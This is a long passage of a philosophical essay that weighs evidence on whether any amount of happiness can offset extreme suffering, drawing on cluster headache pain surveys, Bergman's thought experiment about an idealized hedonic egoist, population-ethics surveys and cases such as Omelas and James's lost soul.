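Reports from people who have been in extreme pain might show whether it is distinct from other pain, even if none of these marks settles the matter by argument. The largest set of ratings comes from an international survey of 1,604 cluster headache patients, *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (Burish et al., 2021). Patients rated their attacks from 0 to 10, along with other painful conditions they had experienced. Cluster headache averaged 9.7, and 72% of patients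 rated it 10.

| Condition | Respondents who rated it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 1,604 | 9.7 |
| Labour | 308 | 7.2 |
| Pancreatitis | 30 | 7.0 |
| Kidney stones | 239 | 6.9 |
| Gallstones | 111 | 6.3 |
| Gunshot wound | 25 | 6.0 |
| Slipped disc | 261 | 5.9 |
| Migraine | 663 | 5.4 |
| Broken bone | 868 | 5.2 |

A strength of the design is that the people who compare childbirth with cluster headache have been through both. Cluster headache scores 2.5 points above labour, while no two neighbouring conditions in the table from labour down to broken bones are more than 0.6 apart. The larger gap may not reflect a difference in kind, because everyone in the sample has cluster headache, and patients are likely to reserve the top of the scale for the worst pain they know. Women with unusually painful labours and no cluster headache would presumably give childbirth a 10.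 The gap shows that these patients largely agree on the order of the pains, but not how far apart the pains are.

One patient in the consensus article *Current treatment options for cluster headache* would rather give birth than go through an attack. Most attacks last less than three hours and many labours last longer, so she seems willing to accept more hours of milder pain to avoid a shorter attack. But enough hours of labour might still change her mind. Labour also usually ends with a child, so her preference may not be about pain alone.

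Diaries give more varied results than the survey. In 1981 Russell collected records of 77 untreated attacks from 24 patients, who used a five-point scale and rated 30% of the attacks extremely severe, 22% severe, 26% moderate and 22% slight or very slight. Torelli and Manzoni (2003) asked 42 patients to record one "typical" untreated attack, and 69% of them rated it at 9 or above. But in Snoer and colleagues (2019), 57 patients recorded 500 attacks, and the median rating was 7.3 for treated attacks and 7.0 for untreated ones. *Cluster Headache in Kuwait* reports ratings between 7 and 10 from hospital patients, with a median of 8.5.

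The differences probably come in part from what the researchers asked. Patients who think back over their illness, or choose a typical attack, may think of the bad ones, while a diary also records the mild ones. The disorder's name does not identify a kind of suffering, because its attacks range from slight to the top of the scale. Even a severe attack starts as mild discomfort and peaks in about nine minutes on average. If the pain changes in kind, it must do so during those minutes. Researchers could ask patients at short intervals whether they would press Tomasik's "Stop" button whatever the reward, and see whether the answers change at a consistent intensity. If they do, the consent test would be supported by evidence as well as a thought experiment.

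Gómez-Emilsson and Percy proposed the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis, according to which the strongest human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the weakest. They asked 77 people to rate their most intense experiences, and half rated the most intense at least twice as high as the second most intense.

*Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain from cluster headaches* goes further and tries a scale on which the worst pain counts ten thousand times as much as the mildest, so that an hour of the worst equals about fourteen months of the mildest. On that scale, the yearly burden of cluster headache, which affects about 3 million people, is greater than that of migraine, which affects more than a billion. A steep finite scale can therefore rank the much rarer condition as the greater burden without assuming any difference in kind. Someone who does believe in a difference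 in kind does not need the weights and can look directly at the paper's estimate that cluster headache patients together spend about 5 million days a year in pain of 9 or above.

### More of the same in the nerves?

Physiology might be a more direct test than ratings. Nerve fibres that detect damage generally fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger, and more of them respond. If nothing else happened, severe pain would differ from milder pain only in degree. But graded input can also trigger a further response once it passes some level, and cluster headache may be an example. Its attacks come with autonomic symptoms, which are changes in functions the body controls automatically, such as a watering eye and a blocked nostril on the painful side. Burish and colleagues explain the link between the pain and these symptoms by a reflex that connects the sensory nerve of the face with the blood vessels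 of the head. They set out to relate the symptoms to maximal pain because it was not clear whether the response is graded.

Controlled experiments are unlikely to show whether the worst pains differ in kind from ordinary pain, since researchers cannot ethically inflict agony on volunteers. Studying pain nerves is also not enough, because akathisia, an inner restlessness that some antipsychotic drugs cause, can torment people who feel no pain. If torture and severe akathisia are both extreme suffering, what they share must be in how the person responds to the state, perhaps in a desperate need for it to end.

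Even if researchers found a process that operates only in extreme pain, this would not show that extreme pain is worse than any amount of ordinary pain. Nausea and headache involve different processes too, and hardly anyone thinks that one has lexical priority over the other. We would also need a reason to think that this process is what makes the pain so bad. Conversely, the lack of a sharp physiological break would not show that extreme suffering can be compensated. Tomasik accepts that the changes in the brain are finite and still regards extreme suffering as beyond compensation. A smooth physiological curve would count only against people who base the difference in value on a natural break in the experience. Gurney, who appealed to experience, may be one of them.

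### Who can judge a pain?

The evidence so far depends on people's judgements of pain, and outsiders have often judged badly. The historian Rob Boddice describes in *Species of Compassion* how Victorian scientists explained away signs of suffering in animals. The anatomist G. M. Humphrey told a Royal Commission that a worm's violent contortions on a hook did not necessarily indicate pain. The psychiatrist James Crichton-Browne compared the apparent agony of some experimental animals to the sound of a piano when someone strikes the keys. They had a point about anaesthetised animals, but their arguments also made it easier to dismiss real pain.

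Gurney thought that the only conscientious way to estimate another's suffering is to imagine it as one's own, but he seems to have misjudged a frog's pain. He had argued that burns hurt because they destroy the surface tissues, so a frog killed in water that a man could bear would not feel this pain. In *Vivisection and Anæsthetics*, an 1882 letter in The Spectator, the physician George Hoggan welcomed almost all of Gurney's moral reasoning but attacked his facts. He asked whether Gurney had never put his hand in water that was too hot to keep it in but raised no blister.

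People today similarly fail to imagine the pain of cluster headaches. *Current treatment options for cluster headache* reports an average delay of six years before diagnosis, and says that family, friends and colleagues struggle to understand the condition because patients have no visible handicap. The delay may be due more to the disorder's rarity than to disbelief about the pain. Larry Schor, a coauthor of the 2021 survey, told The Hospitalist that "headache" is a terrible word for the condition. The survey's comparisons with better-known pains can help people who have never had an attack understand it.

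Past experience is not a complete remedy either, since Tomasik finds that he cannot recall how awful his own worst suffering felt. Sidgwick's critics can therefore answer his appeal to experience by saying that a calm philosopher may underrate even the pains he has had. But someone in agony is also badly placed to compare it with happiness, because a person whose consciousness holds nothing but pain can no more imagine happiness properly than a happy person can imagine torture. Tomasik concludes that there is no impartial point from which to judge, and he sides with the person in agony. Cluster headache patients may come closest to an impartial view, because during a bout they pass between agony and ordinary life several times a day, but even they must compare the state they are in with one they only remember or expect.

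## Would it be rational to accept torture for later happiness?

Nobody can judge agony and happiness impartially from experience, but we can imagine a being who could. In 2025 the utilitarian writer Aaron Bergman described one, the "Idealized Hedonic Egoist". It never makes a logical error, knows exactly what every possible experience feels like, and cares only about its own pleasure and suffering. It will live through everyone's experiences in whatever outcome it chooses. Bergman offers it 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by any amount of happiness. He asks readers to imagine the torture as a combination of being boiled alive, suffocation, their worst nightmare and the grief of a mother who let her son play near a canyon edge and watched him fall, with none of the relief the body normally provides. The happiness can include love, awe and bliss, and can last until the heat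 death of the universe.

Bergman would refuse, and he thinks he would still refuse if he were ideally rational. He also imagines accepting and being asked, once the torture is over, whether it was worth it. He thinks he would call it a terrible mistake.

The being's choice bears on morality because the being will have every experience in the outcome it chooses. Hedonistic total utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter, ranks outcomes by the experiences in them, so the outcome that is best for the being is also the best outcome according to the theory. If the being would refuse the torture however much happiness came with it, then no amount of happiness offsets the torture.

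Making the chooser selfish is a good idea because nobody in the story exploits anybody, so a reader who refuses is not just objecting to exploitation, as readers of the Omelas story may be. Treating everyone's experiences as one life is more controversial, but it makes offsetting easier to accept, since the person who suffers also gets all the happiness. If happiness cannot offset the torture even then, it can hardly do so when it goes to other people.

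### Predicting a perfect chooser

Bergman thinks it is hard to defend the view that someone would refuse the deal out of bias while a perfectly rational being would accept it. The choice is simple and selfish, and the scenario is designed to remove bias, so anyone who holds this view must believe that bias remains even then. He compares the case to economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from their choices. A shopper can make a mistake in one shop, but it is a much stronger claim that her choices contradict her deepest values.

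However, the scenario removes bias only from the being, and we still have to guess what it would choose without knowing, as it does, what a billion years of bliss would be like. Bergman also stipulates that the being cares about pleasure and suffering in exact proportion to their "hedonic significance". It must then accept the deal for enough bliss if the torture and the bliss stand in some finite proportion, but it may refuse every offer if they do not. So we need a view on whether happiness can offset torture before we can predict its choice. Bergman partly concedes this, saying that the choice depends on the nature of the experiences and that no axiom settles it. He calls the thought experiment an intuition pump and would be largely satisfied with a reader who accepted his reasoning but would honestly accept the deal.

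The remaining evidence is the reader's own reaction, which may change with the details. A friend of Bergman's, who thinks the ideal being should accept the deal, pointed out that the offer feels different if the torture lasts 70 minutes or 70 billion years. If every moment of such torture is beyond compensation, the length should not matter, and anyone who refuses 70 years should also refuse 70 minutes. Bergman began his essay ready to say that even the briefest extreme suffering is beyond compensation, but ended it unsure. He suspects that touching a hot pan for a nanosecond does not feel like a nanosecond in the middle of an hour spent touching it.

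If length does matter, the result is awkward. If happiness can offset a five-minute cluster headache but not an hour-long one, it seems that preventing a single hour-long attack should take priority over preventing a million five-minute ones.

Some people might also refuse the torture if the bliss were their own but accept it if the bliss went to others. Bergman rightly wants to exclude this variation, because a mother who would undergo torture for her children may be acting out of love, without thinking that the trade is good for her.

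### When every offer gets the same refusal

Suppose a woman refuses the deal when the bliss lasts ten billion years, when it lasts 10^100 years, and when the number of years is too long to write out. If all three refusals feel equally clear, she cannot tell from that feeling whether the compensation ratio is infinite or only larger than anything on offer. Even bliss until the heat death of the universe is finite. If that is 10^100 years away, a common rough figure, refusing it shows only that she wants more than about 10^98 years of bliss for each year of torture.

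Thornley made a similar point in reply to Bergman. Someone could hold that one second of a cluster headache takes trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to offset, which would have the same practical implications as the threshold view without its theoretical problems. Bergman thinks the difference between a huge ratio and an infinite one matters less than it seems. He says a person who wants an unimaginably large number of good years for one hour of cluster headache is closer to his view than to that of a person who would accept a month. That is true for most decisions, but only an infinite ratio rules out offsetting.

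The woman's identical refusals may come from scope neglect, the tendency to overlook how large a quantity is. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds when they considered each number separately. Likewise, a million years of bliss and a trillion may both seem like just a very long time. We may also underrate the torture, since we can't properly imagine 70 years of it. But the torture stays the same length while the bliss grows without limit, so our failure to appreciate the extra bliss pushes us towards refusal.

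This weakens the evidence from refusal without showing that acceptance is right. Shorter tortures would make a better test. Bergman's friend suggested asking how many years of bliss would compensate for boiling at 100 degrees for an hour, then for half an hour, and so on down to one second, or for burns to only a hand or an arm. Suppose someone asks for one year of bliss for ten seconds of torture. At the same rate, an hour would require 360 years of bliss, and 70 years of torture would require about 221 million. She may well refuse that trade, though it follows from the rate she set. She could say that long torture is worse than its length suggests, because hopelessness builds up. In that case, the bliss she asks for should rise faster than the length of the torture, and her answers would show how much faster.

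Refusing ten seconds of torture for any amount of bliss would be better evidence for Bergman's view than refusing 70 years of torture. Eighty years of bliss last about 250 million times as long as ten seconds, and most of us have some idea of how long eighty years are, so someone who refuses that trade is less likely to be misled by numbers too large to picture.

Daniel Filan, a researcher who had debated an earlier version of the argument with Bergman on a podcast, thinks enough pleasure can offset any suffering. He objected that torture followed by pleasure is the wrong test, because suffering changes people, perhaps permanently, and the survivor may not be able to enjoy the pleasure. Bergman was willing to put the pleasure first, and in his later version he stipulates that the being does experience the happiness.

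Filan preferred to test offsetting with a gamble. He believes he would risk any terrible experience if the probability were small enough and the reward good enough. Bergman considered a gamble that risked living the life of one of the worst-off factory-farmed animals. He would definitely refuse a 1% risk, and was about evenly split at one in a million. At one in 100 trillion, he felt that the bad outcome was not going to happen. He attributed this reaction to rounding a tiny probability to zero, and he trusts his judgement more when he pictures one victim among 100 trillion happy people.

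Filan trusts the thought experiment about the gamble more, because we accept small risks for fun all the time, such as swimming where there might be sharks, but rarely flip a switch that harms one person and benefits many. Practice probably makes people wiser about ordinary risks, but nobody has practice with risks of one in 100 trillion. Both thought experiments therefore fail at about the same point, when the numbers become too large or too small for us to grasp intuitively.

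### What people say in surveys

In a related study, Caviola and his colleagues asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. In one version, some people always feel as if they were falling in love and the others always feel as if they were being tortured. In the other version, everyone alternates between the two states. Participants said what percentage of the people, or of the time, would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The averages were 76% for people and 75% for time, or about three parts happiness to one part suffering.

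The version about time is closer to Bergman's offer, and taken literally, it contradicts him. At a ratio of three to one, 210 years of falling in love would offset 70 years of torture. But the survey asks for a percentage, so someone who thinks that nothing offsets torture can only answer 100%, and averaging hides her answer. Participants also judged an imaginary world without having to volunteer for it. The researchers asked them separately whether they would relive the worst day of their lives in order to relive the happiest. Those less willing tended to want a higher share of happiness, but the correlation was weak (−0.11).

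The second study had 356 participants and used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). A person at −1 or +1 felt only slightly worse or better than neutral. Four groups each considered a different world. The last column of the table shows how much a unit of suffering must count, relative to a unit of happiness, for the two to balance in the average answer, if "extreme" means 100 and "mild" means 1.

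| Happy people are | Unhappy people are | Happy share needed | Happy people per unhappy person | Implied weight of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 | 162 |
| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

No single ratio fits these answers. Four or five people who feel barely better than neutral can apparently make up for one person in the worst suffering imaginable. Yet in a world where 62% of people enjoy the best bliss imaginable and the rest feel slightly below neutral, the happiness only just offsets the suffering. Participants seem to have adjusted their answers only a little for intensity, though a hundredfold difference should have changed them much more. This is scope neglect again, so the three-to-one figure is a poor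 guide to how much happiness would offset torture.

The first two studies do not show whether people think suffering matters more than equally intense happiness, or just imagine it as more intense. In the third study, the researchers therefore told 278 participants that the two were equally intense, so that an hour of each would feel neutral on the whole. They used only mild feelings, which they thought people could more easily imagine as equal. On average, participants still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or 60% of the time, a ratio of happiness to suffering of about 1.5 to 1. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Many people give happiness and suffering equal weight when both are mild, but the researchers did not repeat the test with torture.

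Different wording produces very different ratios. When the researchers asked how many times more extremely happy people than extremely unhappy people there would have to be, the median answer was 8.5 instead of the usual 3 to 4. In another pilot, participants imagined a button that would create a new world with 10 suffering people, and said how many happy people the world would need before they would push it. The median was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1, according to *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022). The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. Participants wanted another person to get at least 800 minutes of similarly intense pleasure before they would push it. When the pleasure would instead go to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be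 enough.

Contestabile suggests that the button makes people think about what they are permitted to do, as well as which world is better, and that responsibility deepens their empathy. He does not believe a rule against causing harm fully explains the answers, because participants accepted the trade at 100 to 1. But people can also make exceptions to such a rule when enough is at stake, so answers to the button version may still reflect reluctance to harm people more than the badness of their suffering. The versions without a button are more relevant to Bergman's question.

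Answers are similarly unstable when researchers ask about adding one person to the world. In a study of 157 people by Caviola and colleagues, participants judged that adding an extremely unhappy person was about as bad as adding an extremely happy person was good. In a pilot that asked people to imagine a magical machine with a button, creating a happy person scored only 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the published finding for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had only weak confidence in it because he expects such answers to depend on context. In *The psychology of population ethics*, a discussion of the research on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the researchers said the work was mainly meant to describe people's views and warned against simply accepting lay people's intuitive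 reactions.

### Years of health for years worse than death

Health economists ask people about trades within their own lives to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. Their usual scale gives full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and people rate some conditions below zero, as worse than death. In a British survey of about 3,000 adults in the 1990s, which the economist Paul Dolan analysed in 1997, participants rated such conditions by making a choice that closely resembles Bergman's offer. They chose between dying at once and living ten more years, beginning in the bad condition and ending in full health. Interviewers varied the split until the two options seemed equally good. Someone who was indifferent between death and four bad years followed by six healthy ones was saying that the six years just offset the four.

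The worst condition in the survey left a person confined to bed, unable to wash, dress or do any usual activity, in extreme pain and extremely anxious or depressed. Its final value was −0.594. Under the survey's scoring, a value of −0.6 means that six healthy years make up for four bad ones, so the typical respondent seems to have thought that a modest amount of health could make up for the condition.

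The survey could not distinguish someone who required 40 to 1 from someone who would have refused any offer, because its most generous offer was three months in the condition followed by nine years and nine months of health, or 39 to 1. Dolan's analysis rescaled the answers so that none could fall below −1, which kept a few extreme answers from dominating the average. This made sense for setting health budgets, but it hides the people who might agree with Bergman. Respondents also had to imagine "extreme pain" from a few words on a card, and most would not have thought of anything like being boiled alive.

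### Did evolution make us overrate suffering?

An evolutionary argument gives another reason to distrust refusals. An animal that dies of an injury loses all the offspring it might still have had, while a single mating adds only a few. Natural selection may therefore have given animals pains that are stronger than any of their pleasures. The researcher Carl Shulman used this argument in 2012 to explain why the pleasure of orgasm may be less than the pain of a deadly injury. He saw no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures, which could make up for great pains. If the argument is correct, we may be right about how bad torture is but refuse Bergman's deal only because we have never felt a pleasure strong enough to match it.

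In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding accepts most of the biology behind the argument. He answers the objection that winning big can be worth more than avoiding death, since a powerful man may have dozens of children, by noting that this takes many separate matings and one death prevents them all. But he denies that the biology shows that the best possible pleasure is as intense as the worst possible pain, or that equally intense pleasure would offset the pain. He also thinks that our narrow experience is no reason to favour offsetting, because we are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest pleasure. Knutsson, replying to Shulman, does not dispute that there could be beings who feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can. If so, we have to imagine worse suffering as well as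 greater bliss, and Bergman's offer already includes the worst conceivable torture.

Vinding also cites people who compare intense happiness with milder suffering. The writer Anthony DiGiovanni reports that even clearly more intense happiness does not seem to him to compete with suffering for moral priority. The meditator Roger Thisdell has had many experiences of unusually intense bliss and still argues that pleasure does not exist as something positive. If people refused trades only because human pleasures are weak, their reluctance should disappear when a strong pleasure is compared with a milder pain, and for these two men it does not. But they are not typical, and Thisdell's conclusion would mean that pleasure cannot offset even a headache. Evolution might also have made us care more about avoiding a pain than about gaining an equally intense pleasure, and this bias would still affect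 comparisons with a stronger pleasure.

Other biases may push in the opposite direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that our deepest bias is towards existence, and that we will do almost anything to prolong our own. If he is right, we are probably eager to believe that happiness makes up for suffering, since otherwise many lives might not be worth their pain. Vinding suspects that our biases favour offsetting overall, but this is a guess, since nobody has measured them against each other. Still, someone who refuses Bergman's deal does so despite any bias towards existence.

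Bergman and Filan had already disagreed about existence bias on the podcast. Bergman thought that evolution might have made our reluctance to die irrational. Filan replied that when he learns that evolution gave him a desire, he concludes that the desire is really his. By the same reasoning, our evolved horror of agony is really ours too, and evolution gives us no reason to discount it. Bergman doubts the evolved wish to live but trusts the evolved horror of agony, so he has to explain why evolution discredits one and not the other.

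Bergman answers that evolution can lead us to truths by accident. It made us care about our relatives, and reflection then taught us that distant strangers matter just as much. This is a fair reply, but it relies on reflection, and people who have reflected on suffering disagree. He also thinks the argument hardly weakens reports from people in extreme pain. If a patient says that no happiness would be worth this cluster headache, the truth of her claim need not depend on how good pleasure can get. But her claim is about all happiness, including kinds that no human has felt. It would be true regardless of how good pleasure can get only if her pain outranks every possible pleasure, which is what her report was supposed to show.

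### Before, during and after

A person can judge a trade of suffering for happiness before, during or after the suffering, and the three judgements may differ. In a mild example, Bergman ran short of food on a backpacking trip and was very hungry for about five days. While it lasted, he made a mental note that it was bad in a way he could not normally appreciate, because he expected to forget. Judgements made beforehand are the least informed about suffering, and nearly all survey answers are of this kind. They can also overestimate how bad something will be. Patients with long-term conditions often rate their own health higher than healthy people who imagine having the condition do, probably because the patients have adapted. But people may not adapt to agony as they do to a disability, so this finding gives little reason to expect torture to be less bad than it seems beforehand.

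Defenders of offsetting often prefer the judgement of people who have been through the experience and can choose again. Some women decide to have another child after a painful labour, and some workers stay in jobs that regularly injure them. Their choices show that they think the gains are worth the pain. One critic replies with the case of a man who loves extreme sports and has a terrible accident. In his agony he wishes he had never taken up the sport, or even been born. A few months later the memory has faded and he starts again. His return shows that he now expects the sport to be worth the risk, but that judgement may depend on how much he has forgotten, so it does not show that his earlier wish was mistaken.

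Judgments made in hindsight also have a selection problem, because we mostly hear from survivors who are well enough to talk. People whom torture has destroyed can't tell us whether it was worth it. Bergman similarly warns that the quotations we find from cluster headache patients leave out those who took their own lives.

Some writers also distrust retrospective judgements because they think of a person as a series of short-lived selves, so that a happy survivor who approves of the torture is approving of someone else's suffering. But this would weaken every judgement about another time, including the sufferer's. If the survivor can't speak for the person being tortured, that person can't declare the survivor's centuries of joy worthless either.

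A person in pain knows how bad it is, while everyone else has to imagine it, so she should be able to correct estimates that people make beforehand. But agony leaves her badly placed to judge how much happiness would make up for it. The best evidence would come from people who have experienced both agony and happiness and who give the same answer in both states. The patient who accepts two weeks of pain for ten good years will usually judge the choice the same way before and after, and even in the worst hours she may still think she chose well.

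Nobody has experienced both 70 years of the worst torture and ages of bliss, but researchers could look for stable answers on a smaller scale. They could ask cluster headache patients during an attack, an hour after it and in the middle of a long remission how many healthy years would make up for one attack. If a patient gave much the same finite number each time, that would be evidence against Bergman. If she said during the attack that no number would be enough, but gave a modest one an hour later, researchers would still have to decide which answer to believe.

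## Can some people's happiness make up for other people's suffering?

Suppose cluster headache patients named the same modest number of healthy years whenever researchers asked how many would make up for their pain. That would suggest that happiness can offset agony when the same person has both. It would not show whether a stranger's happiness can offset a patient's agony, since the patient would get none of that happiness.

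In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper criticised utilitarians for treating pain as a negative quantity of pleasure, as Sidgwick had done. He held that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when one person feels the pain and another the pleasure (quoted in Vinding 2020, *Suffering and happiness*).

Mogensen notes that, taken literally, Popper's remark suggests that we should always choose the outcome with the least suffering, whatever happens to happiness. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, thinks Popper meant only that our duty to relieve suffering is stronger than our duty to promote happiness. Popper also made a claim about duties when he wrote that suffering makes a "direct moral appeal" for help, while nothing similar calls on us to make a contented man happier. Mathison complains that Popper gives hardly any argument for this claim. W.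 D. Ross held the more moderate view that one person's pleasure can outweigh pain we inflict on another, but only if the pleasure is substantially greater.

### Separate persons

Popper's "least of all" reflects what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that each of us has only our own life and a benefit to one person does nothing for another. John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he objected that utilitarians apply to a whole society the reasoning that suits a single person. The idea gives two reasons to think that happiness can offset suffering within a life but not between lives. First, the patient's ten good years compensate her for the pain, while the torture victim gets nothing in return. Second, the patient can decide whether the trade is worth it, but the people who gain in the torture case cannot accept the trade on the victim's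 behalf.

A total utilitarian can grant all of this. They need only claim that the outcome as a whole is better, not that anyone has compensated the victim, just as a tax can do more good than harm without repaying everyone who pays it. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard asks separately whether equal amounts of good and bad count equally in a person's own life, and whether equal amounts of well-being and ill-being count equally in moral value. The answers can differ, so the victim's lack of compensation does not determine how good the outcome is. We would also need a reason why uncompensated suffering should count for more when we rank outcomes.

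There is some evidence that people weigh trades between lives differently from trades within one life. Mathison discusses an example by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve in which a healthy young woman learns that she will soon develop one of two conditions, with a 50% chance of each. One would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres. The other would confine her to bed except for part of the day, when she could sit in a wheelchair with help. Before she knows which she will get, she must choose between a treatment that would completely cure the mild condition and one that would improve the severe condition enough for her to sit up by herself all day. People in surveys are generally indifferent between the treatments, so a stranger choosing for her could reasonably pick either. Now suppose that half of a group will get the mild condition and half the severe one, and that we can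 treat only one half. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think we must treat the people with the severe condition. Survey participants said they would rather treat one such person than a few hundred with the mild condition.

The benefits are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from who gets them. But the example compares two disabilities and gives little evidence about happiness. Mathison adds that the example concerns whom we ought to help, which need not match how good the outcomes are. A ratio of a few hundred to one is also finite. Dennis McKerlie thinks intense suffering has a similar priority within one life, where a small relief at the worst time can matter more than a greater relief at a milder time.

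Richard Ryder draws a stricter conclusion, that it is always wrong to cause pain to one person merely to increase another's pleasure. His critics Leuven and Visak imagine a population whose members are not suffering but are not particularly happy either. If we caused one of them a brief, mild pain, everyone else would have a blissful life, and that person would soon return to his usual state. Ryder has to say that causing the pain would be wrong. Vinding replies that the critics describe these people as "muddling on", which makes them sound discontented, and that leaving them alone would seem less absurd if they were perfectly untroubled. This reply helps Ryder only a little, because most of us would probably put up with a brief, mild pain to give thousands of contented people wonderful lives, and would think badly of someone who refused.

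The man with the mild pain in Leuven and Visak's case gets no more compensation than a torture victim does, so the separateness of persons cannot explain why happiness could offset milder pains but not torture. Anyone who accepts that trade but refuses to trade torture for happiness must appeal to how bad torture is.

### The lost soul and the child in the cellar

Jamie Mayerfeld writes that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one", and supports the claim with a thought experiment by William James. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an 1891 address at Yale, James imagined a world that surpassed every socialist utopia of his day and kept millions permanently happy, on the one condition that a "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lead a life of lonely torture. He thought that even if we felt an impulse to grab this happiness, we would at once feel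 how hideous it would be to enjoy it after deliberately accepting such a bargain.

James described the bargain to give an example of a moral feeling that we could not have acquired by associating things with pleasure and relief from pain, not to show that happiness cannot offset torture. His wording also gives Mayerfeld less support than it seems to, because what James calls hideous is *enjoying* happiness that one has knowingly accepted on these terms. An heir may refuse a fortune that his family made from slavery without thinking that the money could do no good. Similarly, someone may refuse James's bargain and still think that a world with the happy millions and the lost soul is better than an empty one.

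In Le Guin's story, the child in the cellar is naked, thin and covered in sores. It used to scream for help at night and now only whines. The citizens know that if anyone rescues it, the happiness of Omelas will end that same day. Mayerfeld discusses only James's case, but the same reasoning would suggest that the citizens who leave are right, because no amount of happiness could offset suffering as bad as the child's. Mogensen thinks that readers object to the city's using the child, and adds that leaving would be a strange way to improve the outcome, since the child goes on suffering and nobody is better off. Leaving makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit. Still, a citizen could believe both that the city wrongs the child and that the city's happiness doesn't make up for the child's suffering, so we can't tell from the story which interpretation is right.

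Mogensen stopped objecting once he imagined the child far away, in a case where the city would be harmed only if someone rescued her. Distance cannot explain the change, because James's lost soul is far away too. The difference is that nobody uses the child in Mogensen's case.

A case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, described in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question*, casts doubt on this explanation. A technician is in agony in a transmitter room during the World Cup, and we can end his pain only by stopping the broadcast. Millions of viewers would lose some excitement but would not suffer. Nobody uses the technician's pain to produce the excitement, so the case has the same structure as Mogensen's version of Omelas. Yet Scanlon thinks we should help the technician however many people are watching. The two reactions may differ because each viewer would lose only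 a little, while each citizen of Omelas would lose a wonderful life. If so, the technician's case supports a limit on adding up small benefits, but it does not show that no amount of happiness could make up for his agony.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding objects that the child's suffering, from isolation and barely enough food, is horrific but mild compared with how bad suffering can be. Someone who holds the threshold view can place the threshold much higher, so Mogensen's willingness to let her suffering continue is little evidence about torture. This is a fair reply, but if the child's misery is below the threshold, the story no longer supports the threshold view either, because readers who side with the citizens who leave must be reacting to something else. James's lost soul is the better example for Mayerfeld, since its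 whole life is torture.

Vinding also thinks that destroying Omelas would have bad effects besides lost happiness, such as frustrated desires. As with Ord's utopia, he would rather ask whether to create such a world when nobody exists yet.

### Packages of torture and happiness

When we compare populations that don't exist yet, total utilitarianism implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

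The Very Repugnant Conclusion adds extreme suffering to the Repugnant Conclusion. It is the claim that any world where everyone has an excellent life is worse than a world with any number of lives of extreme suffering, as long as the second world also has enough lives that are barely worth living.

Suppose that an excellent life scores 100, a terrible life −1,000 and a life barely worth living 1. Ten billion excellent lives add up to 1 trillion, and ten billion terrible lives to −10 trillion. Adding 11 trillion lives barely worth living to the terrible ones brings their total to 1 trillion as well. One more such life gives the world with the terrible lives the higher total, which makes it better on this way of counting. The philosopher William MacAskill considers this conclusion the strongest objection to the view of population ethics that he favours.

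However, much of the repugnance may come from the barely good lives. Someone could think that no number of barely good lives makes up for a century of torture, but that enough wonderful lives do. A purer test is whether a world that combines the terrible lives with the best lives we can imagine is better than an empty one.

In his case against offsetting, Bergman distinguishes between accepting suffering because it is the only way to prevent more or worse suffering, and creating suffering that would not otherwise exist as part of a package with happiness. Every moral theory has to deal with tragic choices of the first kind. In a package, only the happiness that comes with the suffering justifies it. His example of a package is a being who boils alive for a trillion years, along with many happy beings. If happiness can offset any suffering, the package is better than nothing as long as it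 includes enough happy beings. Bergman reports that many of his utilitarian friends recoil and look for a reason why this trade is different. Some accept the conclusion, but very few embrace it.

The contrast does show where offsetting makes a difference, since someone who cares only about suffering can also make the tragic choices. But Bergman writes of creating torture chambers, which suggests a torturer and brings back the wrongdoing that Mogensen removed from Omelas. A utilitarian would prefer the happiness without the torture, and accepts both only if nobody can separate them. The most common cases involve no torturer, such as having children. Every new generation will include some people who suffer terribly and many who are happy, and parents cannot choose to create only the happy ones. Few people find it repugnant to have children under these conditions, though few of them have thought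 of it as accepting some people's suffering in exchange for other people's happiness.

### Relief and bliss

On some views, these packages are objectionable because happiness cannot make up for suffering at all, whether in one life or across many. Mayerfeld allows that enough happiness can balance some suffering within a life, but one of his thought experiments shows the attraction of such views. Surgeons give patients anaesthetics to spare them agony. Suppose there were also a drug that gave people joy as intense as that agony, with no drawbacks. If equally intense joy and agony mattered equally, this drug would be as great a discovery as anaesthesia. Mayerfeld finds it clear that the drug would be less important.

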